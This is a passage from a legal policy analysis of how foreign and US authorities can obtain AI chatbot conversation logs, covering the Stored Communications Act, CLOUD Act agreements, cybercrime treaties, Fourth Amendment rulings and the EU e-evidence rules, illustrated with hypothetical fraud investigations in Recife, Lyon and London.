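The American figures are less complete. The Department of Justice's *Performance Budget FY 2027 Congressional Submission* describes OIA's work mostly through individual cases. In one, OIA carried out dozens of French requests covering more than 175 electronic accounts to help find Mohamed Amra, a drug trafficker whose accomplices had killed two French officials while freeing him from custody. The department says that OIA "cannot keep up" with demand and warns of longer response times. It has a reason to say this in a budget request, but foreign prosecutors who wait for its answers make the same complaint. Funded positions in the Criminal Division, which includes OIA, fell from 899 in 2025 to 806 in 2026. The department wants 910 for 2027,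 but none of the three new programmes in its request is for OIA.

European practitioners describe waits of several months to more than a year for content data. The group that President Obama appointed in 2013 to review American surveillance after Edward Snowden's disclosures estimated that requests to the United States took about ten months on average, a figure that people still often quote. In *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, a report for Congress, Mulligan (2018) quotes the group's description of the process as "too slow and cumbersome". The estimate is 13 years old and predates chatbots and the CLOUD Act, so it isn't a reliable guide to how long the Recife prosecutor will wait.

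Delay also leads to lost evidence. In the SIRIUS survey, 41% of the EU judges and prosecutors surveyed had found at least once in 2024 that data was already gone when they requested it from a foreign provider. Another 43% had made no such requests that year, so the share among those who had was about seven in ten. A third of those affected said the loss had significantly changed the outcome of the case. These answers cover every channel for requesting data, and data is presumably lost more often through the slower ones.

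### Preservation requests and letters rogatory

The prosecutor should therefore send a preservation request before she finishes drafting anything else. Even then, a ten-month procedure would outlast OpenAI's six-month limit on preservation. OpenAI also says it may tell the user about a preservation request "when circumstances warrant", so a careless request could alert the suspect months before the prosecutor receives the chats.

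Countries without a treaty can still send letters rogatory, which are requests from one court to another, but the United States has no treaty duty to act on them. American courts review these requests too, as Mulligan explains, so they still have to meet the legal tests and are usually no faster than treaty requests.

### The EU–US agreement and the Budapest Convention

The EU–US mutual legal assistance agreement, in force since 2010, supplements the treaties that individual EU countries have with the United States. For example, it allows requests by email or fax and sets up ways to trace bank accounts and take testimony by video. It doesn't let a prosecutor in Lyon send an order to an American company, which would require a CLOUD Act agreement. In August 2026, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The EU's e-Evidence Package Takes Effect Today* urged the two sides to pursue one.

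The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, took effect in 2004 and has about 80 members, including the United States and, since 2023, Brazil. It covers electronic evidence of any crime. Members must keep a contact point open day and night, so the Recife prosecutor can have the United States preserve the chats within hours. Members must also keep the data preserved until they decide on the request for it, which in a slow case may take longer than the two 90-day periods in the American statute.

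The convention also allows investigators to open data stored abroad if someone with lawful authority over it agrees. If one of the defrauded pensioners had asked ChatGPT whether the investment was genuine, she could log in and show the police the conversation. Article 18 requires members to give their authorities the power to order subscriber information from providers that offer services in their territory. But Europol and Eurojust found that nine of the 27 EU countries had no legal basis for sending such orders to foreign providers.

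A Second Additional Protocol, which opened for signature in 2022, is meant to speed this up. It would let authorities ask foreign providers directly for subscriber information and create faster procedures between governments for subscriber and traffic data. Chats are content, which it would cover only in emergencies, when someone's life or safety is at risk. The protocol needs five ratifications and had not entered into force when Europol and Eurojust wrote their report in July 2026, although Eurojust's president expected its introduction in August. It binds only states that ratify it, so the United States' 2022 signature alone creates no new route to an American provider.

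### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and about 70 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States was not among them. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and in July 2026 Europol and Eurojust still listed it as upcoming. It could provide a legal basis for electronic evidence requests between many countries that have no bilateral treaty with each other and do not belong to the Budapest Convention.

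Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups object mainly to the convention's scope. Governments can use it to request electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which it defines as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, whether or not a computer was involved. Each country sets its own sentences, so in some places the definition covers criticism of the ruler, blasphemy or gay sex. Critics add that the convention leaves most safeguards to national law and allows a good deal of secrecy, so people under surveillance may never find out.

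Supporters of the convention answer that it has stronger human rights language than earlier UN crime treaties. One article bars any reading of the convention that would allow governments to suppress free expression and other rights. A government may refuse a request if the conduct is not a crime in its own country, or if it has substantial grounds to believe the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, sex or ethnic origin. Supporters also stress that poorer countries need a way to get evidence of fraud and child abuse from abroad.

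The reply works when the government receiving the request wants to refuse it. If the United States ratified the convention, a request for the chats of someone accused of blasphemy would still need approval from OIA and a federal judge, and it would fail for the same reason as the Brazilian speech case. But the convention permits refusal on these grounds without requiring it, and two governments that both jail their critics have no reason to refuse each other's requests. The danger is therefore greatest for users whose chats are held by a provider in a country with weak courts.

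## Does US law bar AI providers from giving chats to foreign governments?

The Recife prosecutor has to go through the Brazilian and US governments because the Stored Communications Act appears to stop OpenAI from sending her the chats. No court seems to have decided whether the Act covers a chatbot. It probably does, but the argument that it does is weaker for a free consumer service than for a business product, and depends partly on what the provider allows itself to do with people's conversations.

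### The ban on disclosing content

Section 2702 of the Act bars providers of two kinds of service offered to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of a customer's communications to "any person or entity", unless the Act makes an exception. An *electronic communication service* gives its users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". The Congressional Research Service (2022) lists phone companies, email providers and social media platforms as examples. A *remote computing service* offers "computer storage or processing services by means of an electronic communications system", as cloud storage companies do.

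The law's exceptions include consent, disclosures needed to run the service, reports of child sexual abuse, and American legal process such as warrants. Since 2018 they have also included orders from governments that have a CLOUD Act agreement. They do not include orders from Brazilian or French courts. Congress wanted to protect privacy and keep people from shunning new communications technology, according to Lawfare, but the ban on disclosure to "any person or entity" is broad enough to cover a Brazilian prosecutor. The domestic privacy law therefore also works as a blocking rule. Propp (2023), in *Navigating Toward an EU-U.S. Agreement on Electronic Evidence*, puts it in the same category as the American laws on wiretapping and on live collection of traffic records.

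A provider that unlawfully discloses stored chats can be sued, and someone harmed by the disclosure can recover at least $1,000 plus legal costs. The felony penalties are in the wiretapping law, which covers messages intercepted in transit.

### Non-content data and emergencies

The Act protects non-content records only from a "governmental entity", which means an American one. OpenAI could therefore send the Recife prosecutor the suspect's name, payment history and login times, though the Act doesn't require it to. Propp describes the American bar as covering "related metadata" as well as content, which is right for live collection but seems too broad for stored records.

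The same definition limits emergency disclosures to foreign police. A provider may disclose content if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay, but only to a "governmental entity". Suppose a user in Recife tells ChatGPT about plans to attack a school the next morning. On the wording of the Act, OpenAI may send the chats to the FBI, which can alert the Brazilian police, but not directly to the Brazilian police. It could give the Brazilian police the user's name and IP address directly, which may be what they need most.

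### Is a chatbot a communication service?

Courts have long accepted that traffic between a browser and a website is electronic communication, which is the starting point for the argument that a chatbot is an electronic communication service. Pell and Salgado (2026) go further in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, arguing from the Act's legislative history that a prompt is the content of a communication even if no second person receives it.

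But even if a prompt is a communication, the company that receives it may not be a communication *service*. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue was neither kind of provider merely because it exchanged data with passengers through its website. JetBlue was communicating with its own customers, and on this view so is OpenAI, since users send prompts to its model and receive the model's replies. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* notes that the Act leaves the government free to seek records from someone who took part in the communication. The Act's consent exception also allows "an addressee or intended recipient" to consent to disclosure, so if OpenAI is the recipient of every prompt, it can consent to disclosing them.

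A supporter of coverage would answer that people use a chatbot as a tool and do not think of themselves as writing to a company, whose staff will normally never see the chat. ChatGPT also lets users message each other, and those messages are hard to distinguish from the private Facebook messages that courts already protect. But a company can be a communication service for one feature and not for another, so protection for messages between users would not necessarily extend to an ordinary chat with ChatGPT.

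The ban on disclosure by communication services may not cover saved chats. It applies to messages in "electronic storage", which means temporary storage on the way to delivery or storage for backup, and a chat history that the user reopens every day is not clearly either of these.

### Is it a computing service?

The definition of a remote computing service fits a chatbot provider better, because the provider stores conversations and processes the user's text on a computer the user doesn't own. The ban also covers material "created by means of computer processing of communications" that the customer sent. That phrase fairly describes a model's answer, though Congress can't have had language models in mind.

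American practitioners mostly accept one or both classifications. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* summarizes a 2026 privacy conference panel whose members agreed that many chatbots are probably both kinds of service, but conceded that the Act's "technical and outdated definitions" could lead a court to disagree. Pell and Salgado want Congress to add a definition of "processing services" to suit modern systems, which suggests that the present text leaves some doubt.

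Most of that doubt comes from a condition in the ban on disclosure by computing services. The ban applies only if the provider holds the content "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" to the customer and has no permission to access it to provide any other service. Many free internet services make their money from such access.

In 2024 the California Court of Appeal held that the Act did not apply to Snap and Meta, because their business models gave them this kind of access to customers' information and let them use it for their own purposes. Adrian Pina, a murder defendant, had subpoenaed the two companies, which argued that the Act barred disclosure. The California Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) lists the case as pending.

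This reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to a general chatbot. OpenAI's staff read conversations that its safety tools flag, and the company trains models on many consumer chats and records the interests of people who see ads. Safety review is the easiest of these practices to defend, since keeping abuse off a service is part of running it. Email companies scan for spam and malware, and if that were enough to exclude a provider from the Act, it would cover few providers of any kind.

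Using chats for training is harder to defend. OpenAI could argue that better models improve the processing that the same user receives. But those models are also used for other customers and in products that did not exist when the user wrote the prompt, so it is hard to argue that the company held the chat "solely" for that user. Using chats for advertising is even harder to defend, because advertising is a service to advertisers.

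The condition depends on what the provider has permission to do, so a company might lose the Act's protection by reserving a right in its terms that it never uses. Protection could also vary between users. Someone who opts out of training might be covered while someone who keeps the default settings is not. The wording permits that reading, although Congress probably did not want a blocking rule to depend on a user's settings.

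The Chamber told the California Supreme Court that the Act should apply even if a business can access messages for legitimate purposes. In another brief, the Wikimedia Foundation and groups in Pakistan, India, Canada and the United States urged the court to reject a reading of the Act that would significantly weaken privacy online, according to Yamada's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in a California Case With Global Privacy Implications*.

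The appeal court's reading fits the words of the computing-service condition fairly well. The main reason to doubt it is that much of the world's free email could then fall outside a law that Congress wrote largely for email. Federal courts do not have to follow a state court's interpretation of a federal statute, and a federal judge who cared about the Act's purpose could easily reach the opposite conclusion.

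### Rulings on chat logs in 2025 and 2026

American courts have handled several disputes over chat logs since 2025, mostly on other grounds. The warrant application for the Sherlock Holmes prompt cited the Act. The FBI's warrant for Grok prompts is sealed, and Pfefferkorn notes that nobody outside the case therefore knows what authority it cited.

Investigators may not always use a warrant. In June 2026 defence lawyers asked a federal court in New York to quash what Inner City Press (2026) describes as a government subpoena to OpenAI, arguing that it was too broad, had the wrong dates and would expose privileged material. Even if the Act covers chats, its text does not always require a warrant. Under some interpretations, a subpoena or a weaker court order is enough for content more than 180 days old or content the user has already opened. A federal appeals court held in *Warshak* (2010)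 that warrantless access to email content is unconstitutional, and large providers have generally insisted on warrants since then. Pell and Salgado want Congress to replace these exceptions with a single warrant requirement.

Civil cases should be a good test of whether the Act covers chatbots, because it has no exception for civil discovery. If it covers them, a provider may not give a person's identifiable chats to their opponent in a lawsuit, even under a subpoena. Yet a San Francisco judge, Harold Kahn, ordered something close to this in April 2026. A woman had sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, Kahn told the company to keep his account locked and give copies of his chat logs to her lawyers within days.

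The publishers' copyright case against OpenAI led to a much larger disclosure. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that on 5 January Judge Stein upheld orders for OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, out of the tens of billions it keeps. OpenAI had relied on a securities case about wiretapped phone calls. According to the National Law Review, Stein found that case different because ChatGPT users, unlike people whose calls are tapped, "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company.

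By contrast, a New York state court in June quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for a defendant's prompts and uploads and ChatGPT's answers (*Assini v Hayward*, Fischer 2026). The defendant was representing himself and had used ChatGPT to prepare his case, so the judge treated the material as preparation for litigation. She didn't mention the Act, though it might have been enough on its own to block the subpoena. The two orders for disclosure are hard to reconcile with the view that the Act covers chats, but rulings about safety, relevance or litigation privilege don't settle what the Act means.

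### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable government searches, and it could require a warrant for chats however courts interpret the Act. The government's usual reply is the *third-party doctrine*, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a customer's bank records in 1976. In *Carpenter* (2018), the Court refused to apply it to 127 days of phone location records, because the records were so revealing and people cannot realistically live without a phone.

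The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended that protection. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had used a warrant to make Google identify phones that had been nearby. The court held that this was a search, even though it covered only a short period and users had turned the location feature on. It compared the location log to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. It also held that people do not give up their privacy just by using a phone's ordinary services. The vote was 6–3 (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026, *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*), and the justices left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

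A chat is more like an email or a private document than a location log is. Suarez and Mieczkowski add that a prompt, unlike a search of a few words, is often a paragraph in which someone reasons aloud and reveals a motive. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that police need a warrant for chat logs.

Some courts have been less protective. Fallon, a lawyer writing about *Chatrie*, contrasts it with *Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. Prompts are like searches in one important respect, since users type both for a company's computer to read and respond to.

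Federal trial judges disagreed about chatbots even before *Chatrie*. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *Heppner* that a criminal defendant could not keep prosecutors from using documents about possible defence arguments that he had made with Claude. Jones Day's *Federal Court Rules That a Defendant's Communications With Generative AI* (2026) quotes his view that users lack "substantial privacy interests" in chats on a publicly accessible platform. The next month, in *Morgan v. V2X*, a case involving someone litigating without a lawyer, a federal court in Colorado found that people can reasonably expect some privacy when they use an AI tool, even though they know that a company collects and stores what they type.

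Neither case decided the Fourth Amendment question, and in May the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal ruling on it. After *Chatrie*, the better argument is that the government needs a warrant to obtain an ordinary chat history. The argument may be weaker for agents and plug-ins. The Perkins Coie panel warned that a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy if many companies can see the same data.

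All of this gives the suspect in Recife very little protection. The Fourth Amendment restricts the US government, so it doesn't apply if an American company chooses to send chats to Brazil. Even when American officials collect the chats, a Brazilian living in Brazil may have no Fourth Amendment rights. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents. How that rule applies to a foreigner's data on American servers is less clear.

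### What changes abroad if the Act does not apply

If the Act doesn't cover ChatGPT, OpenAI can send the chats directly to the Recife prosecutor without breaking it. The suspect would then depend on OpenAI's own policy on foreign requests and any other law that applies, such as EU data protection law for European users. Users elsewhere might complain that the company broke a promise in its privacy policy, but by then the police would have the chats.

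An American provider would also lose a reason to refuse. If a Pakistani court demanded the chats of someone accused of blasphemy, the company could no longer reply that US law forbids it to comply. It might still refuse on principle, which is easier for a company with no staff or assets in Pakistan.

Treaty requests would change as well. The request in the Recife hate speech case fails because the conduct would not justify an American search warrant. Without the Act, American officials might be able to get the chats with an ordinary order to produce documents, which doesn't have to meet the test for a warrant. A court might still require a warrant on constitutional grounds, and the Office of International Affairs could still decline to help, but the user's protection would depend more on an official's discretion.

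The classification affects more than police requests. Pervaiz (2026) notes in *The Stored Communications Act at 40* that the same two definitions also shape the CLOUD Act and Section 702, the foreign surveillance law. A company that avoided one duty by arguing that the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover it might therefore avoid others, including some that protect its users.

### Three products compared

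The argument for coverage is weakest for a free chatbot, especially if the provider trains on chats or sells advertising. It is stronger for a paid account without ads whose owner has opted out of training. The provider's lawyers may treat both accounts alike because the company needs one policy for all its users, but a court could treat them differently.

An AI feature inside an email service is easier to classify. Email is the standard example of an electronic communication service, so if a user asks an assistant to summarize an inbox, the messages remain protected. The summary is probably protected too, because the law defines contents as "information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. But if the user connects the inbox to ChatGPT and OpenAI makes its own copy of the emails, that copy is protected only if OpenAI is also a covered provider.

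An enterprise interface, through which a business sends data to a model and gets answers back, most resembles the computing services of 1986. The provider processes the data for a customer, and business contracts usually forbid training on it. The Act probably stops the provider from sending this data to a foreign government. But the business, as the customer, can consent to disclosure even if the employee who wrote the prompts objects.

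Investigators may not need the provider in such cases. The Justice Department's written policy is to seek an enterprise's data from the enterprise first, and Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) describes a proposal to turn that policy into law. Foreign police can do the same in their own countries. If a Brazilian bank keeps its customers' chats with an American model, the Act doesn't block a Brazilian order to the bank for those chats, because the bank is a party to them.

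## What does the CLOUD Act let governments demand directly?

The CLOUD Act of 2018, which added the Stored Communications Act's exception for some foreign orders, has two parts that people often confuse in public debate. The first lets American investigators demand data from any provider within US jurisdiction, wherever the company stores it. The second lets governments that have an agreement with the United States send their own orders to American providers. A country therefore can't shield its citizens' data from American warrants by declining to sign an agreement. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (Balsillie Papers, 2026) makes this point even though it opposes an agreement for Canada. The American power already exists, and an agreement would give Canada a matching power over US providers.

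### American warrants for data stored abroad

The part of the CLOUD Act that covers American investigators ended a dispute between the US government and Microsoft. A judge had approved a warrant for a customer's emails in a drug investigation, but Microsoft refused to hand them over because they were stored on a server in Ireland. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for Microsoft. It reasoned that Congress had not meant these warrants to apply abroad, and that this one would invade the customer's privacy in Ireland, where the emails were.

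According to the U.S. Department of Justice, some providers then refused to produce any data they stored overseas, even when the suspect was American and the crime took place in the United States. The ruling also meant that US officials could no longer obtain such data for foreign police who requested it under a treaty. In March 2018, after the Supreme Court had heard arguments in the case, Congress changed the law as part of a large spending bill, which made the case moot.

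A provider must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. "Control" can cover a file that another company holds, if the provider can retrieve it. Investigators need the same warrant as before.

The Lyon suspect's contract is with OpenAI Ireland, so an American judge would ask whether OpenAI's American company can retrieve the chats. The Department of Justice calls this a "fact-dependent inquiry". The American company probably has control if engineers in California can open the European database as part of their ordinary work. The government would find control much harder to show if the Irish company had its own staff and held the only encryption keys.

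Suppose a French AI developer has a sales subsidiary in San Francisco. An American court has power over the subsidiary, but a sales team usually can't open the parent company's chat logs. The government would then have to show that the court has jurisdiction over the parent, which depends on how far the parent has directed its business at the United States. In civil cases about websites, American courts have considered how interactive the site is, whether the company advertises to Americans and how many of them use it. If a chatbot had many paying American subscribers, all of these factors would favor jurisdiction over its developer, even if the company had no American office.

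The rule on control applies only to providers that the Stored Communications Act covers. If a court decided that a chatbot fell outside the Act, investigators would have to rely on ordinary subpoenas and search warrants.

The Department of Justice lists Brazil, France, Ireland and the United Kingdom among the many countries that claim a similar power over data abroad. The American ban on disclosure is therefore what blocks the Recife prosecutor, and a CLOUD Act agreement would lift that ban.

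### Which governments can get an agreement

Before an agreement takes effect, the US Attorney General must determine, with the Secretary of State's approval, that the partner's law and practice robustly protect privacy and civil liberties. The factors include the partner's cybercrime laws, its respect for human rights and the rule of law, its rules on how agencies collect and share data, and its commitment to an open internet. The Attorney General must explain the decision to Congress in writing, and Congress can review the agreement. *The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement* (Deedman and Propp, 2025) explains that such an agreement does not need the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty does. The Attorney General must repeat the determination every five years.

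The partner country's legal standards do not have to match American ones. British police, for instance, must show that an order is necessary and proportionate rather than show probable cause. But the American approval covers only particular British powers: targeted interception warrants, targeted requests for communications data, and overseas production orders, which are court orders for stored data that a company abroad holds.

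### What each order must satisfy

The CLOUD Act also limits the orders themselves, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom* spells those limits out. An order must concern a serious crime, which the agreement defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least three years. It must name a specific person, account, device or other identifier, so the police can't demand the chats of everyone who asked about a certain poison. It needs a reasonable justification based on "articulable and credible facts". A judge or other independent authority must be able to review it before enforcement or in the enforcement proceedings.

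British orders may not intentionally target Americans, wherever they are, or anyone else who is in the United States. They also may not target a foreigner to get information about an American. The protection against American orders is weaker, because it covers people in the United Kingdom but not British citizens elsewhere, such as one on holiday in Spain.

The seriousness of the crime depends only on the law of the country that issues the order. This removes the requirement that the conduct also be a crime in the United States, which blocked the Brazilian hate speech request. The agreement instead has a general rule against using orders to infringe freedom of speech, but it doesn't specify whose idea of free speech applies. British prosecutors also need American permission before they use the data as evidence in a way that raises free speech concerns for the United States. A refusal could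 save a defendant from conviction, but the police would already have read the chats. American prosecutors similarly need British permission to use British data in death penalty cases.

Agreements must also be neutral on decryption, which matters less for chatbots than for encrypted messaging.

### A British order for chat logs

Suppose the Metropolitan Police are investigating a man in Croydon who persuaded several widows to send him money for invented medical bills. A detective believes the man wrote his messages with ChatGPT, which OpenAI's American company provides to users in London.

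Under the US-UK CLOUD Act agreement, British authorities can directly require American providers to preserve data, such as chats, straight away. They can also demand subscriber details. Both powers apply to any crime, serious or not. British preservation demands have the same time limit as American ones.

If she wants to show the chats themselves to a jury, she needs an overseas production order, because British courts almost never admit material from an interception warrant as evidence. A circuit judge must approve each of these orders, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) from IPCO, the body that oversees British surveillance powers. Fraud carries up to ten years in prison in England, well above the agreement's threshold.

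The police must also make reasonable efforts to check that the man is not American. A British passport and a Croydon address are not enough if he also has a US passport. The agreement does not cover the account if he shares it with an American girlfriend.

The order then goes to the Home Office, which sends British requests through its Investigatory Powers Unit, according to The Record. Officials there check the order, certify in writing that it complies with the agreement and send it to OpenAI. The order reaches OpenAI without a US Department of Justice lawyer reading it or an American judge approving it.

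The agreement covers a chatbot company more clearly than the Stored Communications Act does. It applies to any private company that lets the public communicate, or process or store data, through a computer system. It sets no conditions on what else the company does with the data, so OpenAI's use of chats for training would not affect whether it is covered.

OpenAI can object if it reasonably believes that the order breaches the agreement. It would normally take the objection to the Home Office first and, if that failed, to the Department of Justice. If the department upheld the objection, the agreement would no longer apply to the order, and the American ban on disclosure would apply again.

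If nobody objects, only British law obliges OpenAI to comply, and a British court would have to impose any penalty for refusal. But because of the agreement, that court no longer has to consider whether it is ordering the company to break American law.

OpenAI would send the chats to the Home Office. British officials must delete, seal or set aside anything irrelevant to a serious crime and not needed to prevent serious harm. They can't pass the chats to a third country unless the US consents or the chats are already public. They also can't issue an order on another government's behalf, so the Recife prosecutor couldn't get her suspect's chats through a colleague in London.

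But British police could seek the same Brazilian's chats for a British case. The agreement bars Britain from targeting Americans and people in the United States, but lets it target almost anyone else. Britain should notify the country where the target is, unless notice would harm security, an investigation or human rights.

These limits apply only when Britain invokes the agreement. If the Stored Communications Act does not cover ChatGPT, Britain might be able to send OpenAI an order under British law alone, without following the agreement's rules on serious crime or American targets.

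### Can police read an AI conversation live?

The British agreement covers "stored or live communications", and its definition of a provider is broad enough to include chatbots. It therefore seems to let British agencies intercept an AI conversation as it happens, if British interception law also covers the service. An interception order must last for a fixed period, no longer than is reasonably necessary, and is allowed only if the agency can't get the same information by less intrusive means. Governments can't use mutual legal assistance treaties to have each other's providers wiretapped.

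To comply with an interception order, the provider would have to copy each new prompt and answer to the British authorities. Deedman and Propp note that some companies can supply only stored content. Interception would add little for an ordinary ChatGPT account, because the service saves each conversation and the police could collect the saved chats repeatedly. It matters more for customers with zero retention agreements. Their provider keeps no text after the model answers, but it has to process readable text to produce the answer, and an interception order could in principle capture the text at that point. The US-UK agreement does not oblige any company to build an interception system.

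The published figures do not show whether any interception request has gone to an AI company.

### Thousands of British requests and 63 American ones

The British agreement took effect on 3 October 2022, and the Department of Justice sent Congress its first report on it in November 2024. According to the report, as summarized in *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025), Britain had made 20,142 requests to American providers by October 2024. Of these, 20,105 were under the Investigatory Powers Act, Britain's main surveillance statute, and 37 were overseas production orders.

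Salgado, who used to run Google's work on law enforcement requests, describes the 20,105 as mostly wiretap orders. The Balsillie report compares the British total with the 4,507 wiretap orders that American authorities obtained in criminal cases in 2022 and 2023, in a country with five times the population. This comparison probably exaggerates the amount of live surveillance. Deedman and Propp explain that a British interception warrant also covers messages the provider has already stored, and that some British agencies can't use production orders, so they need an interception warrant even for old emails. The official split therefore shows which legal power Britain used, but not how much of the data was live.

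Collecting stored data can be more intrusive than intercepting future messages. IPCO found that a request under the agreement sometimes returned large amounts of content from several years, whereas an ordinary interception warrant collects up to six months of future messages. It told MI5, the domestic security service, that its officers were not thinking enough about this. MI5 replied that the judges overseeing surveillance only had to consider whether it was right to target the person, not each account. IPCO disagreed and required every agency to tell the judges how far back a request for stored data goes. A request for a long-standing ChatGPT account would raise the same problem.

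British agencies said the agreement contributed to 368 arrests and the seizure of 94 firearms and 3.5 tons of drugs in the first half of 2024, and helped identify 41 threats to life. These figures suggest the agreement is useful, but the report to Congress doesn't give the share of requests that produced anything of value.

The United States made just 63 requests to British providers in the same two years, all but one for stored data. Few British providers have users around the world. Most are phone companies whose customers live in Britain, where American orders can't target them. Some British companies were also reluctant to comply because they feared liability under British data protection law. Some told Deedman and Propp privately that they would prefer a clear legal duty to comply, since nobody could then accuse them of volunteering customers' data to a foreign government.

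### Speed, localization and oversight

The main argument for these agreements is speed. The detective in London does not have to go through two central authorities and an American court in a case where the suspect and victims are all British. CSIS asks why American law should stand in the way when Japanese police want emails between two Japanese murder suspects about a killing in Japan. There seems to be no good reason, provided that the Japanese courts are fair.

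Supporters also hoped the agreements would shorten the queue for everyone else, but this has not happened yet. Britain still uses its treaty with the United States as often as before. Most of its requests under the new agreement used interception powers, and Salgado calculates that at most 37 could have replaced treaty requests. This may change, since Deedman and Propp expect production orders to rise sharply as British police and judges get used to them.

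Another argument for these agreements is that they weaken the motive for data localization, a legal requirement to store data within a country's borders. Governments that can't get evidence from American companies are tempted to impose this requirement because they hope local servers will be easier to reach. With an agreement, local police can get the data wherever it is stored. The theory is plausible, but two agreements with close allies are a poor test of it. The temptation is probably stronger in countries such as India and Brazil, which have no agreement. Britain reportedly ordered Apple to weaken its encryption in 2025 despite having an agreement. According to Stars and Stripes (2025), two members of Congress then asked the Attorney General to re-examine the finding that British privacy protections were "robust".

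The main objection is that no American judge reviews each order. Salgado, who supports the agreements, told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado* (2025) that the US government used to learn something about foreign investigations from treaty requests, and that it loses this information when orders go directly to providers. The Department of Justice may hear of a bad order only if the provider complains. An unnamed provider told the department that British secrecy rules restricted what it could report about British practices.

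Defenders of the agreements reply that the partner country's own judges check the orders. That is a fair answer for Britain, where a judge approves each production order in advance and IPCO inspects the agencies that use the agreement. It would be weaker for some future partners, because the agreement requires only that independent review be available before or during enforcement. If a provider simply complied, a judge might never see the order.

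The agreement does little to help the suspect. It gives private people no right to have evidence excluded, and the two governments can't take their disputes about it to a court. Each government must periodically review the other's compliance, but neither has to publish anything in particular, though providers may report their own statistics. Messages that Americans send to a suspect can also be collected incidentally, for example if the suspect has connected an inbox to the chatbot.

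Salgado proposes that foreign governments send the Department of Justice a copy of each order, perhaps giving it a short period to object. This seems sensible because it would restore some oversight without requiring a judge to approve every request. But with thousands of orders a year, the department would probably read only a few closely.

### Australia, Canada and later agreements

The United States signed an agreement with Australia in December 2021 that closely resembles the British one, and it took effect in 2024. According to CSIS, both agreements are nearly as broad as the CLOUD Act allows, cover live surveillance as well as stored data, and restrict the use of evidence in death penalty cases. In June 2025 Salgado thought the Australian agreement was not yet fully operational, and company reports showed that Australia had used its agreement much less than Britain had.

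Canada announced talks with the United States in March 2022 and still has no agreement. Neither government has published the terms under discussion. Canadian critics object that American and Canadian privacy law are too different, partly because Canadian courts reject the third-party doctrine. The Canadian Bar Association wants Canadian authorities to check American orders, and it wants treaty procedures to remain in place for data about Canadians. The Balsillie report argues that the treaty process is slow because of staffing problems, which governments could fix without giving up judicial review.

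A Canadian surveillance bill, C-22, has complicated the talks. An analysis by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, suggests that the bill may prepare the way for an agreement (Policy Options, 2026). An article in Lawfare argues that it could hinder one, because it would let Canada require providers to build in access for the authorities. Republican leaders in Congress have also criticized the bill on cybersecurity grounds, but describe the talks as "ongoing", according to Unpublished's *Trump Wants to Tap Your Phone. Ottawa Might Let Him*. On 3 December 2026 the Canadian Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 6 and sent it back to the House of Commons with modest amendments. *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026) reports that senators had rejected a proposal to stop the government from using part of the bill to make providers decrypt data or weaken encryption.

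The United States is also negotiating with the European Union. CSIS would like the United States to approach Brazil, India and South Korea too, and to offer narrower agreements to countries whose legal systems differ more from its own. Such an agreement might cover only stored data from a six-month period, a short list of crimes, or requests from one agency with a good record. It could also restrict targets to people in the requesting country. Even a narrow agreement with Brazil could be enough for the Recife fraud case, in which the prosecutor wants two months of stored chats from a suspect in her own city.

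## What can an EU prosecutor demand under the e-evidence rules?

Since 18 August 2026, a French judge has been able to send an order directly to a provider's legal presence elsewhere in the EU and normally expect an answer within ten days. In those cases the judge no longer needs a CLOUD Act agreement, which French judges cannot use. Before then, a request from Lyon to a provider in Dublin went through both governments, much like the Recife prosecutor's request to Washington.

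The e-evidence rules consist of a Regulation and a Directive. The Regulation creates the orders and binds every member state except Denmark. The Directive requires each provider to name an *EU addressee*, the establishment or legal representative that receives orders and carries them out. The *enforcing authority* in the addressee's member state is notified of some orders and may refuse them. It enforces any order it does not refuse.

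### Does the Regulation cover chatbots?

The Regulation covers phone, email and messaging companies, domain name services, and other online services that let users communicate with each other. It also covers online services that store or process data for their users, "provided that the storage of data is a defining component of the service", so processing alone is not enough. A chatbot processes data, since the preamble defines processing as any technical operation that creates or alters data, but it is less clear that storage is a defining component of the service.

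The main argument that the rules cover ChatGPT is that it saves conversations and memories. Someone who uses it for a long project relies on that record much as they rely on a cloud drive. But most people use ChatGPT for its answers, which they would still get if they deleted every chat. The preamble also excludes online legal and accounting services, even though an online accountant surely keeps clients' files, and a chatbot that helps with a tax return is rather like that accountant.

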